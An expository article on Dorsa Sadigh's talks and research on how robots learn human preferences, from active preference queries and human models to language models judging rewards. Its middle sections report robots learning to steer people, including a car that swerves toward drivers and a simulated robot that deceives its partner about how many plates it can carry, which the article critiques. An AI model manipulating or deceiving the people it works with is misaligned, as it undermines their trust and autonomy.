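# Dorsa Sadigh's public talks on human-centered robot learning and alignment

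## Who Dorsa Sadigh is and how a robot can learn what a person wants

Dorsa Sadigh is a roboticist at Stanford University who studies how robots learn from people and act around them. She earned her bachelor's degree at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2012 and her doctorate there in 2017, both in electrical engineering and computer sciences. Stanford's *Dorsa Sadigh* page lists her as an associate professor of computer science and of electrical engineering, on partial leave from June 2025 to May 2027. She is also a senior fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), and Stanford HAI's *Dorsa Sadigh* profile lists a Sloan Fellowship and a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation. A 2025 conference page, *Early Career Spotlight*, also lists her as a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

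Her talks are unevenly documented. For some, such as the 2025 spotlight talk and a Stanford HAI weekly seminar, the organizers published an abstract, which is good evidence of what she planned to argue but not of what she said. Slide decks include the formulas and results she showed, usually without her explanation of them. Only recordings contain her own words. The published experiments behind the talks are much better documented, and the early ones matter most for understanding the rest because she kept returning to them.

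Sadigh's talks start from the problem that a robot has no built-in knowledge of what the people around it want. In them, alignment means making a robot's objective match what the people it serves want.

### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

A robot chooses each action from what it observes by following a rule called a policy, which is usually a trained neural network. To judge a policy, engineers write or learn a reward function, a formula that gives the robot's behavior a higher score the closer it is to what is wanted. Zhao (2024) gives a toy example in *Alignment and Active Learning in HRI*, a lecture on human-robot interaction that uses Sadigh's method as its main case. A robot crosses a floor on which there is a snack to pick up and a puddle to avoid. Its reward is the sum of four features, each multiplied by a weight: snacks collected (5), distance from the puddle (2), distance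 from the finish (−1) and steps taken (−1). Other things being equal, a three-step detour to fetch one snack is worth making, because the snack adds 5 to the reward and the steps subtract 3.

Finding the weights is the hard part. A common approach starts with demonstrations, which are recordings of a person performing a task or guiding the robot through it. The robot can copy them directly, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers the reward function that the demonstrator seems to have been maximizing.

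In her slide deck *Interactive Learning in the Era of Large Models*, Sadigh calls expert demonstrations "difficult to collect, variable, and suboptimal". Her reasons go back to her doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), where she argued that people struggle to steer a robot arm with seven joints, and that drivers can show a car how they drive but not how they would like to be driven. Someone who tailgates may want an autonomous car to keep its distance, so even a perfect copy of her driving could teach the car the wrong behavior. The slides therefore separate learning how people act from learning how they want the robot to act.

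Ordinary driving data also contains few of the situations where preferences matter most, such as a choice between two bad outcomes. Asking people for scores doesn't help much either, because few people could say whether a lane change deserves a 6 or a 7 for safety. Most could, however, watch two lane changes and say which they liked better.

### Learning from comparisons

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues built a method on that last observation. The robot shows a person two behaviors and asks which is better, a question called a preference query. The method is "active" because an algorithm picks each question based on the answers so far. The dissertation gives the full mathematics.

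Call a stretch of behavior, with all its positions and actions, a trajectory ξ. Adding up the features over the whole trajectory gives a list of totals, Φ(ξ), and the reward is

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ),

where w is the list of weights and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". The designer supplies the features; the algorithm has to learn w. It begins by treating all weight lists of length at most 1 as equally likely.

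A question consists of two trajectories, ξA and ξB, that start from the same situation, with any other car making the same moves in both. Learning depends only on the difference between their feature totals, φ = Φ(ξA) − Φ(ξB). If w · φ is positive, a person with weights w gets more reward from A; if it is negative, they get more from B. Each question divides the space of candidate weights along a flat boundary, and the robot favors the side that matches the person's answer.

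"Favor" is the right word, since people make mistakes. Sadigh models the person as noisily rational: she usually picks the better option and errs more often when the two are close in value. Write the answer as I = +1 for A and I = −1 for B. The probability of the answer, given w, is then 1 / (1 + exp(−I w · φ)), the S-shaped logistic curve. For the computation Sadigh replaces this curve with a simpler one of similar shape,

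f = min(1, exp(I w · φ)),

and multiplies the belief in each candidate by it. Candidates that agree with the answer keep all their weight. Candidates that disagree lose some, and lose more the more strongly they disagree, but none drops to zero, so one careless answer cannot rule out the truth. The simpler curve has a practical advantage too. The algorithm represents its beliefs by a random sample of weight lists, and with this curve it always knows a good place to start sampling.

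That leaves the choice of question. For any possible φ, the algorithm computes how much belief it would expect to remove if the person chose A, and how much if she chose B. It takes the smaller of the two and looks for the question that makes this smaller number as large as possible:

maximize over φ: min { E[1 − f(w) if A], E[1 − f(w) if B] }.

Here E is the average over the current beliefs. Taking the minimum means the question has to be useful whichever answer the person gives. The search covers only differences φ that two physically possible trajectories could produce, which is a serious restriction.

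Suppose, for example, that a car's behavior has two features, speed and clearance from other vehicles, and that the passenger is equally likely to weight them in any of three ways: (0.9, 0.1), mostly speed; (0.5, 0.5), both equally; or (0.1, 0.9), mostly clearance. The question φ = (1, −1) is whether the passenger prefers a drive that is one unit faster and one unit closer to other traffic than the alternative.

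| Candidate w | w · φ | f if she picks the faster drive | f if she picks the roomier drive | Belief after "faster" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.449 | 0.41 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | −0.8 | 0.449 | 1 | 0.18 |

Either answer removes 0.551 of one candidate's weight and nothing from the other two, an average of 0.184. If the passenger picks the faster drive, the beliefs move from a third each to 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. The even-handed candidate keeps its full weight whichever drive she picks, because a passenger with those preferences would be indifferent between the two.

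If φ = (1, 1), one drive is both faster and roomier than the other, and it is better under every candidate, with w · φ = 1. If the passenger picks it, nothing is removed, so the guaranteed removal is 0 and the algorithm skips the question. If she picked the worse drive, all three candidates would shrink by the same factor, so their relative standing would not change.

The algorithm looks only one question ahead. Sadigh proved that if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible strategy, it removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of what that strategy would. For example, about 2.3 times as many questions guarantee 90 percent of the best result. The proof does not account for errors from sampling or imperfect optimization, and it assumes the logistic curve rather than the simpler replacement.

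### A test on simulated driving

Sadigh tested the method on a simulated road with two cars. Five features described the driving: distance from the road's edges, keeping to a lane, speed, heading and avoiding collision. She fixed hidden true weights and had an ideal simulated user answer every question according to them, so the test involved no human error. The score was the average cosine between the learned and true weights. It starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the two point the same way.

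Sadigh's method was compared with two other methods. The first, which was non-active, picked a traffic situation at random, drew two weight lists from the current beliefs and showed the best trajectory for each. The second chose its questions actively, but from a ready-made set instead of constructing new ones. Sadigh's method came closer to the true weights than either (t(1999) = 122.4 against the first and 35.4 against the second, p < 0.0001 for both). These figures show that the advantage was consistent but don't measure its size. After 200 questions the learned weights had settled close to the true ones.

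A variant of the experiment helps explain the second result. Sadigh let the algorithms choose any feature difference, without having to find two real drives that produced it. Active choice still helped, but constructing questions from scratch no longer beat searching a ready-made set. Construction had helped in the original experiment because the physics of the cars makes good questions hard to find by chance.

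Two hundred questions is far more than most passengers would tolerate. In a follow-up study with people, Sadigh asked each participant only ten, starting from a reference set of beliefs. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate driving based on their learned weights and driving based on altered versions of those weights. They tended to prefer the learned version, but most ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that the method could tailor driving to the individual, which was much of the reason for asking people. Sadigh attributed this to the simulator and the features.

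### Where the method falls short

If a passenger hates sudden braking but no feature measures it, the car can't learn to brake gently, however many questions she answers. The algorithm will wrongly attribute her choices to speed and clearance. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* presents a method that learns the features from comparisons along with the weights. Another option is to drop the assumption that reward is a weighted sum. *Publications*, the list kept by Sadigh's laboratory, ILIAD, includes a 2024 journal article that learns rewards from comparisons by Gaussian process regression, a way of fitting curves without fixing their shape in advance. Both approaches make the reward function more flexible, which leaves more to learn from comparisons that each provide at most one bit of information.

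Speed is an easier problem to solve. The person has to wait while the algorithm runs a new optimization for each question. Sadigh's group reduced the wait by generating several questions at once, according to a Stanford AI Lab blog post, but the algorithm then cannot adjust later questions in a batch based on the answers to earlier ones.

The volume-removal rule for choosing questions has a weakness. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), which Sadigh co-wrote, proved that under the logistic curve, no question scores higher by this rule than showing the same trajectory twice. The probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, so the two expected removals do as well, and no question can guarantee more than 0.5. An identical pair gets exactly 0.5, because both answers are equally likely under every candidate. In the passenger example, the sensible question φ = (1, −1) also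 gets 0.5, so the rule ranks it no higher than a pointless one.

Bıyık and colleagues attribute the method's success to the optimizer usually getting stuck at a more useful question before it found the pointless one. The proof doesn't apply to the simpler curve in Sadigh's algorithm, because that curve's values for the two answers need not add up to 1. An identical pair gives f = 1 for every candidate and removes nothing. But her guarantee of near-optimal performance assumes the logistic curve, which has the flaw, so it doesn't cover the simpler one.

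Even when the two options differ, they may differ too little for a person to judge. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot that wants to know how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 meters per second. Splitting the range in half leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. They proposed choosing questions by information gain instead, which can be written as a subtraction:

information gain = (robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's own uncertainty when answering).

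A good question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person finds obvious. When the two options are identical, both terms are one bit and the information gain is zero. In the passenger example, the gain is about 0.07 bits for φ = (1, −1). It rises to about 0.58 bits when the contrast is five times as large, φ = (5, −5), while logistic volume removal still gives 0.5.

They compared the two rules in simulation and with people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real Fetch robot, which has an arm on a mobile base. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). For the car and the tossing robot, they also preferred the resulting behavior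 (p < 0.05). This finding is more important because easy questions would be of little use if they taught the robot less. The researchers did not compare the Fetch robot's resulting behavior because computing its best trajectories would have taken too long.

The paper also added an "About Equal" answer, which stops the identical pair from being the best question under volume removal. It added a stopping rule too, under which the robot stops asking once no remaining question is worth the burden of asking it, such as the person's time. In simulation, the robot learned faster with information gain than with volume removal, whether or not the person could answer "About Equal".

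The robot uses a human model, a computable description of how someone will act or choose, to work out which questions a person will find easy. Information gain cannot supply this model, and Bıyık and colleagues name the model's accuracy as the main limit on their approach. If people do not choose in the noisily rational way that the formula assumes, the robot will misjudge which questions they find easy and draw the wrong conclusions from their answers.

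## Talks of 2020 to early 2022: robots need better models of people

Sadigh also discussed the accuracy of human models in *Interaction-Aware Planning*, a talk on autonomous driving she gave in October 2020. Her abstract describes a dilemma for engineers, which she proposed to address by building better models of people. If engineers assume the worst of every other driver, the car will be very safe but timid. For example, a car that allows for the chance that any driver might speed up to hit it may never merge into heavy traffic. If engineers instead prove strong safety guarantees under narrow assumptions about other drivers, those guarantees hold only while the drivers behave as assumed.

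In a Stanford Engineering profile, Sadigh recalls spending the first three years of her doctorate studying whether anyone could prove that autonomous cars would be safe. She then realized that one of the biggest problems was understanding how people interact with the cars and how the cars influence them.

### Cars that plan around their effect on drivers

A typical autonomous car of the time predicted where other vehicles would go and planned to stay out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, objected that other drivers react to what the car does. In their poster's lane-change example, a car that treats the driver in the next lane as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while one that predicts she will brake in response merges ahead of her.

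To predict such reactions, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a driver's reward function from people's driving in a simulator. The car's planning problem then has a second problem nested inside it. Write uR for the car's planned actions, uH for the driver's actions, and RR and RH for their reward functions:

driver's predicted response: uH*(uR) = the uH that maximizes RH(uR, uH)

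car's plan: the uR that maximizes RR(uR, uH*(uR)).

For each plan it considers, the car computes the driver's best response, then chooses the plan that maximizes its own reward given that response. It repeats the calculation at every step. In her dissertation, Sadigh explains that she did not model the encounter as a full game, in which the driver also tries to influence the car, because such a game is intractable and people don't tend to follow game-theoretic equilibria in everyday tasks.

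Some of the car's behavior looked like signaling, though no one had programmed the car to signal its intentions. At an intersection, it backed up slightly, which led the human driver to go first. According to a 2021 Innovators Under 35 profile, the car also learned to cut drivers off and to swerve toward them to make them change lanes.

Merging ahead of a driver is safe only if she brakes. Sadigh warns in her dissertation that robots can endanger people by relying on inaccurate models learned from data, and this model would not fit a driver who is looking at her phone. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) addressed part of the problem by having the car test the driver first. For example, it might inch into an intersection and use her reaction to estimate how attentive or aggressive she is. This probing identified driving styles much better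 than passive observation did.

### Three models of how people choose

The October 2020 abstract describes three human models. A rational person always picks the option with the highest expected reward, meaning the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. A noisily rational person usually does. If R(a) is the expected reward of option a, the probability that she chooses it is

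P(a) = exp(θ R(a)) / Σ exp(θ R(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b. The number θ, called the rationality coefficient, sets how reliable she is. At θ = 0 she chooses at random, and as θ grows she approaches perfect rationality. With two options and θ = 1, this is the logistic curve from Sadigh's work on preference queries.

Stanford AI Lab explains in a blog post that the formula can never make a worse option the most likely choice, whatever the value of θ. Suppose someone can have $100 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, so the formula predicts that at least half of people will take it. In practice, most people tend to take the $100. The formula comes closest to matching this at θ = 0, where it predicts an even split.

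Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, took their third model from behavioral economics. Under Cumulative Prospect Theory, people respond to distorted versions of the rewards and probabilities. A gain of R feels like R^α, with α between 0 and 1, so the step from $100 to $130 feels smaller than the step from $0 to $30. For losses a further multiplier, λ, can make a loss weigh more than an equal gain. A probability p of a gain feels like

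w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

which, for γ below 1, inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. The risk-aware model puts these distorted values into the noisily rational formula. The table applies all three models to the choice, with α = 0.9, γ = 0.7 and θ = 0.1 picked for illustration.

| Model | Value of the sure $100 | Value of the gamble | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 100 | 104 | Everyone gambles |
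| Noisily rational | 100 | 104 | 60% gamble |
| Risk-aware | 63 | 54 | 71% take the $100 |

Most of the change comes from the probabilities. An 80 percent chance of winning feels like 68 percent, so the chance of getting nothing feels like 32 percent instead of 20.

### Yellow lights and falling towers

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine driving a rental car back when the traffic light ahead turns yellow. Running a red light would bring a $500 fine, while stopping would make them late and bring a different fine. The researchers varied the chance that the light would turn red (5 or 95 percent), the time to decide (8 seconds or no limit) and what participants knew about the odds.

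Most people chose to stop in every condition, even when the chance of a red light was 5 percent and accelerating had the higher expected reward. Carelessness does not explain this, since 93 percent of choices were optimal in control questions where one option was far better. The two models fitted the answers equally well when the light usually turned red, but the risk-aware model fitted much better when it rarely did (p < 0.001).

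That result is weaker than it looks, because the risk-aware model has five more adjustable parameters than its rival and the researchers appear to have scored both models on the same answers they fitted them to. A split between two options is a single percentage, which a flexible formula can match almost exactly. So the survey shows that people make choices the noisily rational formula can't represent, but it gives less evidence of how well the risk-aware model would predict a new person's choices. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameters could cause overfitting when data is scarce.

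The tower study used the predictions in a task where a person and a Fetch robot stacked five cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one was quicker to build and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 percent of the time, for an average of 21 points. In an online survey of 50 people, most preferred the stable tower, giving up one expected point for certainty.

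Ten members of the Stanford community then built towers with the real robot. After ten practice rounds, each did one round with a robot that used the noisily rational model and one with a robot that used the risk-aware model. People built the stable tower in 75 percent of rounds. The noisily rational robot predicted the unstable one and often reached for the cup its partner wanted. With the risk-aware robot, teams finished sooner and the robot's arm traveled a shorter distance (p < 0.05 for both). Participants also felt they had worked more efficiently with it, but their preference for it was just short of statistically significant.

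The study had only ten participants, six of whom had worked with the robot before. The researchers used the distance the arm traveled as a measure of safety because interference made the robot replan and take longer paths, but this measure is indirect evidence at best. The robot also needed the points and the odds in advance, and a robot in a kitchen would rarely have them.

Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower "suboptimal", but a person who gives up one expected point to avoid an 80 percent chance of failure may simply dislike risk. Whether her caution is a bias or a preference matters a great deal for a robot that is supposed to learn what she wants, though not for predicting which cup she will reach for. The study's risk-aware robot went along with its partner's caution and helped build the stable tower.

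### From detailed models to latent strategies

All three models describe a single choice, but people who work with a robot every day change how they behave in response to it. Sadigh and her student Erdem Bıyık recorded a talk on this topic, "Walking the Boundary of Learning and Interaction", for a NeurIPS workshop in December 2020, and she gave it again in a Stanford HAI seminar in February 2021. The seminar abstract, on Stanford HAI's page *HAI Weekly Seminar with Dorsa Sadigh* (2021), introduces latent strategies, short lists of numbers that summarize how a partner is currently behaving. The workshop abstract has the same idea, but only the seminar abstract ends with a plan to discuss "influencing humans".

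Sadigh's laboratory, Stanford ILIAD, explains the reasoning on its research page *Learning and Influencing Interactions*. Game-theoretic models like the one in the 2016 car don't scale to long, repeated interactions. People cope with them despite their bounded rationality, which means they choose sensibly but within limits of time, memory and attention. The laboratory concludes that these interactions must have a simpler underlying structure, which a robot could learn too.

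Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, turned this into a method called LILI, for "learning and influencing latent intent". They assume that a partner keeps one strategy, z, throughout an interaction, such as one shot in air hockey, and may change it before the next. The robot never observes z. It sees only its own situation, actions and rewards, and it learns in three steps:

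1. A neural network called an encoder reads the record of the last interaction and outputs eight numbers, its guess at the partner's next strategy.
2. A second network, the decoder, uses those numbers to predict what will happen in the next interaction and what reward the robot will get. Its errors train both networks, so the eight numbers come to hold whatever is useful for prediction.
3. The robot's policy takes the eight numbers as an input, and the robot improves it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward.

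Influence comes from what the policy maximizes. Instead of the reward from the current interaction alone, LILI maximizes a discounted sum over all of them,

Σ γ^i × (expected reward in interaction i),

where γ, here a discount factor just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. What the robot does now affects the partner's next strategy, so it pays to steer the partner toward strategies that suit the robot.

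In a simple simulation, for example, the robot chases a hidden target on a circle. If the robot ends a round inside the circle, the target moves one step clockwise; if it ends outside, the target moves one step counterclockwise. A version of LILI that optimized only for the current round learned to reach the target each time. The full version learned to stop short or overshoot, which kept the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point, and it earned more reward. Xie and colleagues say that it "traps" the other agent.

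They also tested LILI on two real robot arms playing air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last made a save. A blocker moving at random stopped 18 percent of shots, and one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning stopped 44 percent, mostly by guarding one side. A blocker trained with LILI stopped 91 percent. When the researchers added a bonus for saves on the left, the LILI blocker got the striker to shoot left 41 percent of the time, compared with about a third for a version not trained to influence the striker.

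There is much less evidence about people. One expert player took 40 shots at each of two blockers. The ordinary blocker stopped 18, while LILI without influence stopped 29. The expert followed the same rule as the robot striker, so the test didn't cover unfamiliar human habits. Xie and colleagues had meant to test the full version with people, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle and failed when human shots were imperfect. They had also planned a study with at least ten participants, but pandemic restrictions delayed their lab work. The experiment therefore shows a robot influencing another robot but provides no evidence that LILI can influence people.

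### Conventions and stable partners

Sadigh calls these compact representations "conventions" in the abstract of *Learning and Influencing for Interactive Robotics*, an undated lecture at Argonne National Laboratory. Ordinarily, a convention is a habit partners settle into, such as which of two volleyball players takes a ball that lands between them. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) separated such habits from the rules of the task. A robot that has learned the rules with one partner can keep them with a new partner and learn only that partner's conventions.

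The Argonne abstract also promises to show how to "influence and stabilize" conventions. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, had a robot do this by rewarding it for keeping its partner predictable:

total reward = (1 − β) × task reward − β × (change in the partner's strategy since last time).

The weight β sets how much predictability counts. A volleyball player trained this way might step back from the ball every time, so that her partner learns to take it and she no longer has to guess. The method helped robots coordinate in simulated driving, communication and manipulation tasks. Wang and colleagues note that the robot loses nothing in the long run by stabilizing its partner's strategy if one of the partner's stable strategies is at least as good for the robot as any other. This condition does not require the strategy to be good for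 the partner.

### Whose interests influence serves

All of this work has that gap. The 2016 car uses the driver's reward function to predict her reaction, but maximizes its own reward. LILI doesn't estimate the partner's reward function. An engineer could add the other person's welfare to the robot's reward, but neither method requires it.

Sadigh presents influence mainly as a benefit. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a paper for a 2019 engineering symposium, she writes that autonomous cars can "positively influence" human drivers and that her planner's actions are more assertive, more efficient and often safer. She also proposes influencing traffic across whole cities. If some autonomous cars take a longer highway, perhaps because their passengers pay less, congestion falls on the shorter one. In traffic simulations, the average delay in the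 best outcome with these altruistic cars was a quarter of the average delay in the worst outcome when everyone chose selfishly. The goal here is at least public, and passengers can see the price they are accepting.

A project with Dylan Losey, then a postdoctoral researcher in her group, is harder to defend in those terms. According to the Innovators Under 35 profile, they taught a simulated robot to share the work of carrying plates with a person. The robot could carry two plates, but it saved effort by misleading its partner into believing it could carry only one. Sadigh and Losey were thinking of future uses such as stroke rehabilitation, where a robot that does too much could hold back a patient's recovery. A patient might well agree to that, but the robot's method is still deception, and the same technique would work for a robot whose goals the patient does not share.

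In a September interview with Computer Vision News (2021), Sadigh said that most research on interaction looked only one or a few steps ahead, although cars and household robots would deal with the same people for long periods. She called the study of how new norms emerge over that time one of her group's most interesting directions. But she warned that a robot on people's roads "guides the system towards behaviors that are undesirable", and added, "We need to worry about it now." She gave no example of such behavior.

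Her warning is consistent with her enthusiasm for influence. If a robot's actions change people's habits whether or not anyone planned it, engineers have good reason to study the effect and choose its direction. But the experiments measured success by the robot's reward or by efficiency on a short task. They did not follow people long enough to see what habits formed, so they can't show whether influence that helps in one encounter is still good for people after many.

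### People who do not fit the model

In February 2022 Sadigh discussed this research with Russ Altman on The Future of Everything, a Stanford Engineering podcast. The episode's chapter list includes cognitive science, bounded rationality, prospect theory and air hockey. The details here come from a summary in Analytics India Magazine, *Stanford professor wants to train robots to understand humans better*, not from her own words.

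According to the summary, Sadigh had asked cognitive scientists and psychologists for models of human behavior while working on autonomous driving, but none had one that an engineer could use. A robot needs a model it can run inside its planning or perception software. Models trained only on human data weren't enough, because people are too unpredictable. Bounded rationality and prospect theory offered a middle way, combining a few assumptions about how people fall short of perfect rationality with parameters fitted to data.

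She also wanted people to learn about robots. The magazine describes a project on teaching people to operate them, which began with the question of why games such as chess and Lunar Lander are hard for humans. If the cause is limited memory or time, a teacher can target the skills those limits make difficult.

The summary lists one problem as unsolved: how a robot should detect that a person is behaving unlike anyone in its training data, and what it should do then. LILI's trouble with imperfect human shots was a small example. *RILI* (2022) points out that both LILI and the stabilizing method also assume that a partner's way of reacting to the robot stays fixed. The RILI project trained a robot with simulated partners who react in different ways, so that it could adapt to a new partner more quickly. This lets a robot handle a wider range of people, but it still needs a way to recognize someone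 outside that range.

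## Talks of late 2022 to 2024: language models as a source of human preferences

At the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Sadigh gave a talk called *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* at a workshop on machine learning safety, and another invited talk at a workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning. The conference's pages give no abstract for either. Her earlier methods had robots learn people's preferences from the people themselves. In the abstracts of her next talks, she proposed getting some of this knowledge from large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text.

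Her abstract for *Learning Representations for Interactive Robotics*, a seminar at Carnegie Mellon in January 2023, covers both approaches. It begins with bounded rationality and latent strategies, the subjects of her earlier talks, then turns to language models that help design reward functions. It ends with early work on a foundation model for robots, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. She used nearly the same abstract at Princeton that March.

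Later in 2023 she gave a talk, *Aligning Robots with Human Preferences*, at an ICML workshop. In the abstract, she calls language models "another source of information" about preferences that are hard to specify. She gave a talk with the same title at a robotics workshop, whose organizers posted only the title and a biography. In December she gave a lecture, *Interactive Learning and Control in the Era of Large Models*, at the Conference on Decision and Control (CDC), and she reused its abstract at Georgia Tech in spring 2024.

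The CDC abstract treats "the value alignment and reward design problem" as one problem. Alignment here still means matching the objective to what the user wants, which is a narrower goal than making a robot or software agent behave well toward everyone. An agent that haggles as stubbornly as its user wants is aligned in this sense, even if the other party finds it unpleasant.

### The cost of asking people

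Sadigh's 2017 method reduced the number of preference queries by assuming that reward is a weighted sum of a few features. A neural network can represent more complicated preferences but needs far more queries. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) points out that PEBBLE, a leading method, needed 25,000 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to open a drawer. A program made these comparisons by looking up the true reward.

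Their remedy was to train the reward network on other tasks first. Comparisons about opening windows and drawers, for example, should give it a head start on doors. They looked for the starting settings ψ that

minimize over ψ: Σ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ).

Here Dᵢ is the set of comparisons from old task i, and L measures how badly the network predicts them. ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ) is the network's settings after one small learning step on that task. Training therefore moves ψ toward a starting point from which one step gives a good reward function for any of the old tasks. A new task should then need only a few answers, which is why the method is called "few-shot".

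After pretraining on ten simulated tasks, the method learned almost all of six new ones with a twentieth of PEBBLE's questions. That still meant 1,250 questions, down from 25,000, and a program was still answering them in place of a person. Hejna and Sadigh then tried four simpler simulated tasks with human users. The algorithm chose the questions on which several copies of the reward network disagreed most, but the two options in these questions often looked identical to people. Bıyık and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2019. Hejna and Sadigh let users skip hard questions and mixed in more random ones. With those changes, their method learned from people's answers better than PEBBLE on most of the tasks.

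Pretraining could also mislead the robot. In a door-closing task, it encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. A robot trained with PEBBLE, which did not encourage this, made progress by slamming its arm into the door.

### A language model as the judge

Few-shot learning reduces the number of questions, but someone still has to watch the robot and answer them. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which Sadigh co-wrote, the user gives a few examples at the start, and a language model does the rest of the judging.

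Their main test was a negotiation game in which two software agents, Alice and Bob, divide books, hats and balls. Each item is worth a different number of points to each agent, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. A user who wants Alice to be a "versatile" negotiator would find it hard to write a formula for versatility but easy to point to an example. Sadigh's slides show the procedure.

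The researchers first write a prompt for the language model that describes the game and gives the user's example. In the example, Alice asks for a book and a hat, Bob makes a counteroffer, and Alice then asks for a book and a ball. The user has labeled Alice's negotiation versatile "because she suggested different proposals". Alice then plays a new game, in which she asks for a book and a hat twice in a row. A small program turns the record of this game into text and adds it to the prompt, which ends by asking whether Alice is a versatile negotiator.

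The model outputs "no", which a second program converts into a reward of 0. A "yes" would have produced a reward of 1. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust Alice's policy, and she plays again, all without further input from the user.

Kwon and colleagues tested four styles (versatile, push-over, competitive and stubborn), giving the model three labeled examples of each. They scored the results against an exact definition of each style, which the language model never saw. For instance, a versatile Alice never makes the same proposal twice. They also tried two simpler games. In one, the agent had to decide when to reject an unfair split of money. In the other, it had to choose outcomes that met a standard such as equality, which the prompt named without giving examples. The table shows how often the trained agents behaved as intended.

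| Task | Baseline | Language model as judge | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting money | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Choosing outcomes | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 33% | 80% | 84% |

According to the slides, the method beat a supervised baseline "by avg. of 46%" and fell short of the true reward by 4%. Both figures are percentage-point differences from the last row of the table, averaged over the four styles (the table's rounded numbers give 47 rather than 46). They measure the trained agent's behavior. The language model's own yes-or-no labels were right 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the baseline.

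The baseline was a small model trained on the same three examples, but it could not use the user's explanations. In the money-splitting game, the two methods did about equally well when both had ten examples without explanations. With a single example and an explanation, the language model stayed accurate and the baseline got worse. When the researchers removed the explanation, the language model's accuracy fell by an average of about 32 percent. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from using a sentence about why an example is good, which saves users from having to label hundreds more negotiations.

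The 4-point shortfall looks small partly because the true reward did not work perfectly either. For example, agents trained on the true competitive reward often failed to reach a deal and got nothing.

In the ten-person study, each participant chose a style, picked three sample negotiations and explained whether each fitted. The researchers trained one agent on these answers and another on the same answers with every yes and no reversed. Participants then rated how well the agents matched the chosen style on a five-point scale, giving the first an average of 3.72 and the second 1.56 (p < 0.001). This shows that people's examples steered the agent in the right direction, but not that the method beats any other, because the only comparison was with an agent trained to do the opposite.

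All of this used GPT-3, and the games were easy to describe in text. A robot's behavior usually has to be seen, so later researchers turned to vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. *RoboReward*, by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), tested 22 of them as judges of robot videos and found that none did well across all tasks, though a smaller model trained for the job came closer to human judges. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), found that rewording an instruction could change the verdict on the same video from failure to success. Switching between describing the action and describing the goal did this for 61 percent of videos with the worst model, 16 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 10 percent with two specialized reward models.

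### Whose preferences a language model supplies

In the negotiation game, the user still gives examples of what she wants, and the language model applies them to new cases. In Sadigh's Lego example, nobody has told the robot tidying a desk which objects to put away. It finds a carefully built Lego sports car, which it should leave on display, and a simple structure of chunky Mega Bloks, which it should put away.

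*Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to decide how a robot should tidy objects. The model first lists questions about each object, such as whether a toy car is made of Lego, and picks a camera angle for answering them. The robot takes a close-up, a vision-language model answers the questions from the photo, and the language model chooses one of five ways to tidy the object. On photographs of 308 objects, this method was about 28 percentage points more accurate than giving the language model only a list of the objects. It was only 6 points more accurate than asking questions without taking close-ups, and that difference was not statistically significant.

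An answer counted as correct if most of five crowdworkers chose it. All the workers were English speakers in the United States or Britain, and they agreed only 67 percent of the time on average. When the researchers added information about personal preferences to eight questions that both their system and a human had got wrong, accuracy rose by an average of 86 percent. Kwon and colleagues concluded that a robot should sometimes ask people what they prefer. They present the language model's judgment as a starting point when no personal feedback is available.

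A language model learns what is normal from the people who wrote its training text and those who rated its answers, and they may have little in common with the robot's owner. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The gap was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it remained when the researchers told the models to answer as members of a particular group. The models represented people over 65 especially poorly, a group that home robots might well serve. Answers to polls about abortion and automation reveal little about how people want a desk tidied, but the mismatch is a good reason not to assume that a model's default suits everyone.

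### When several people teach one robot

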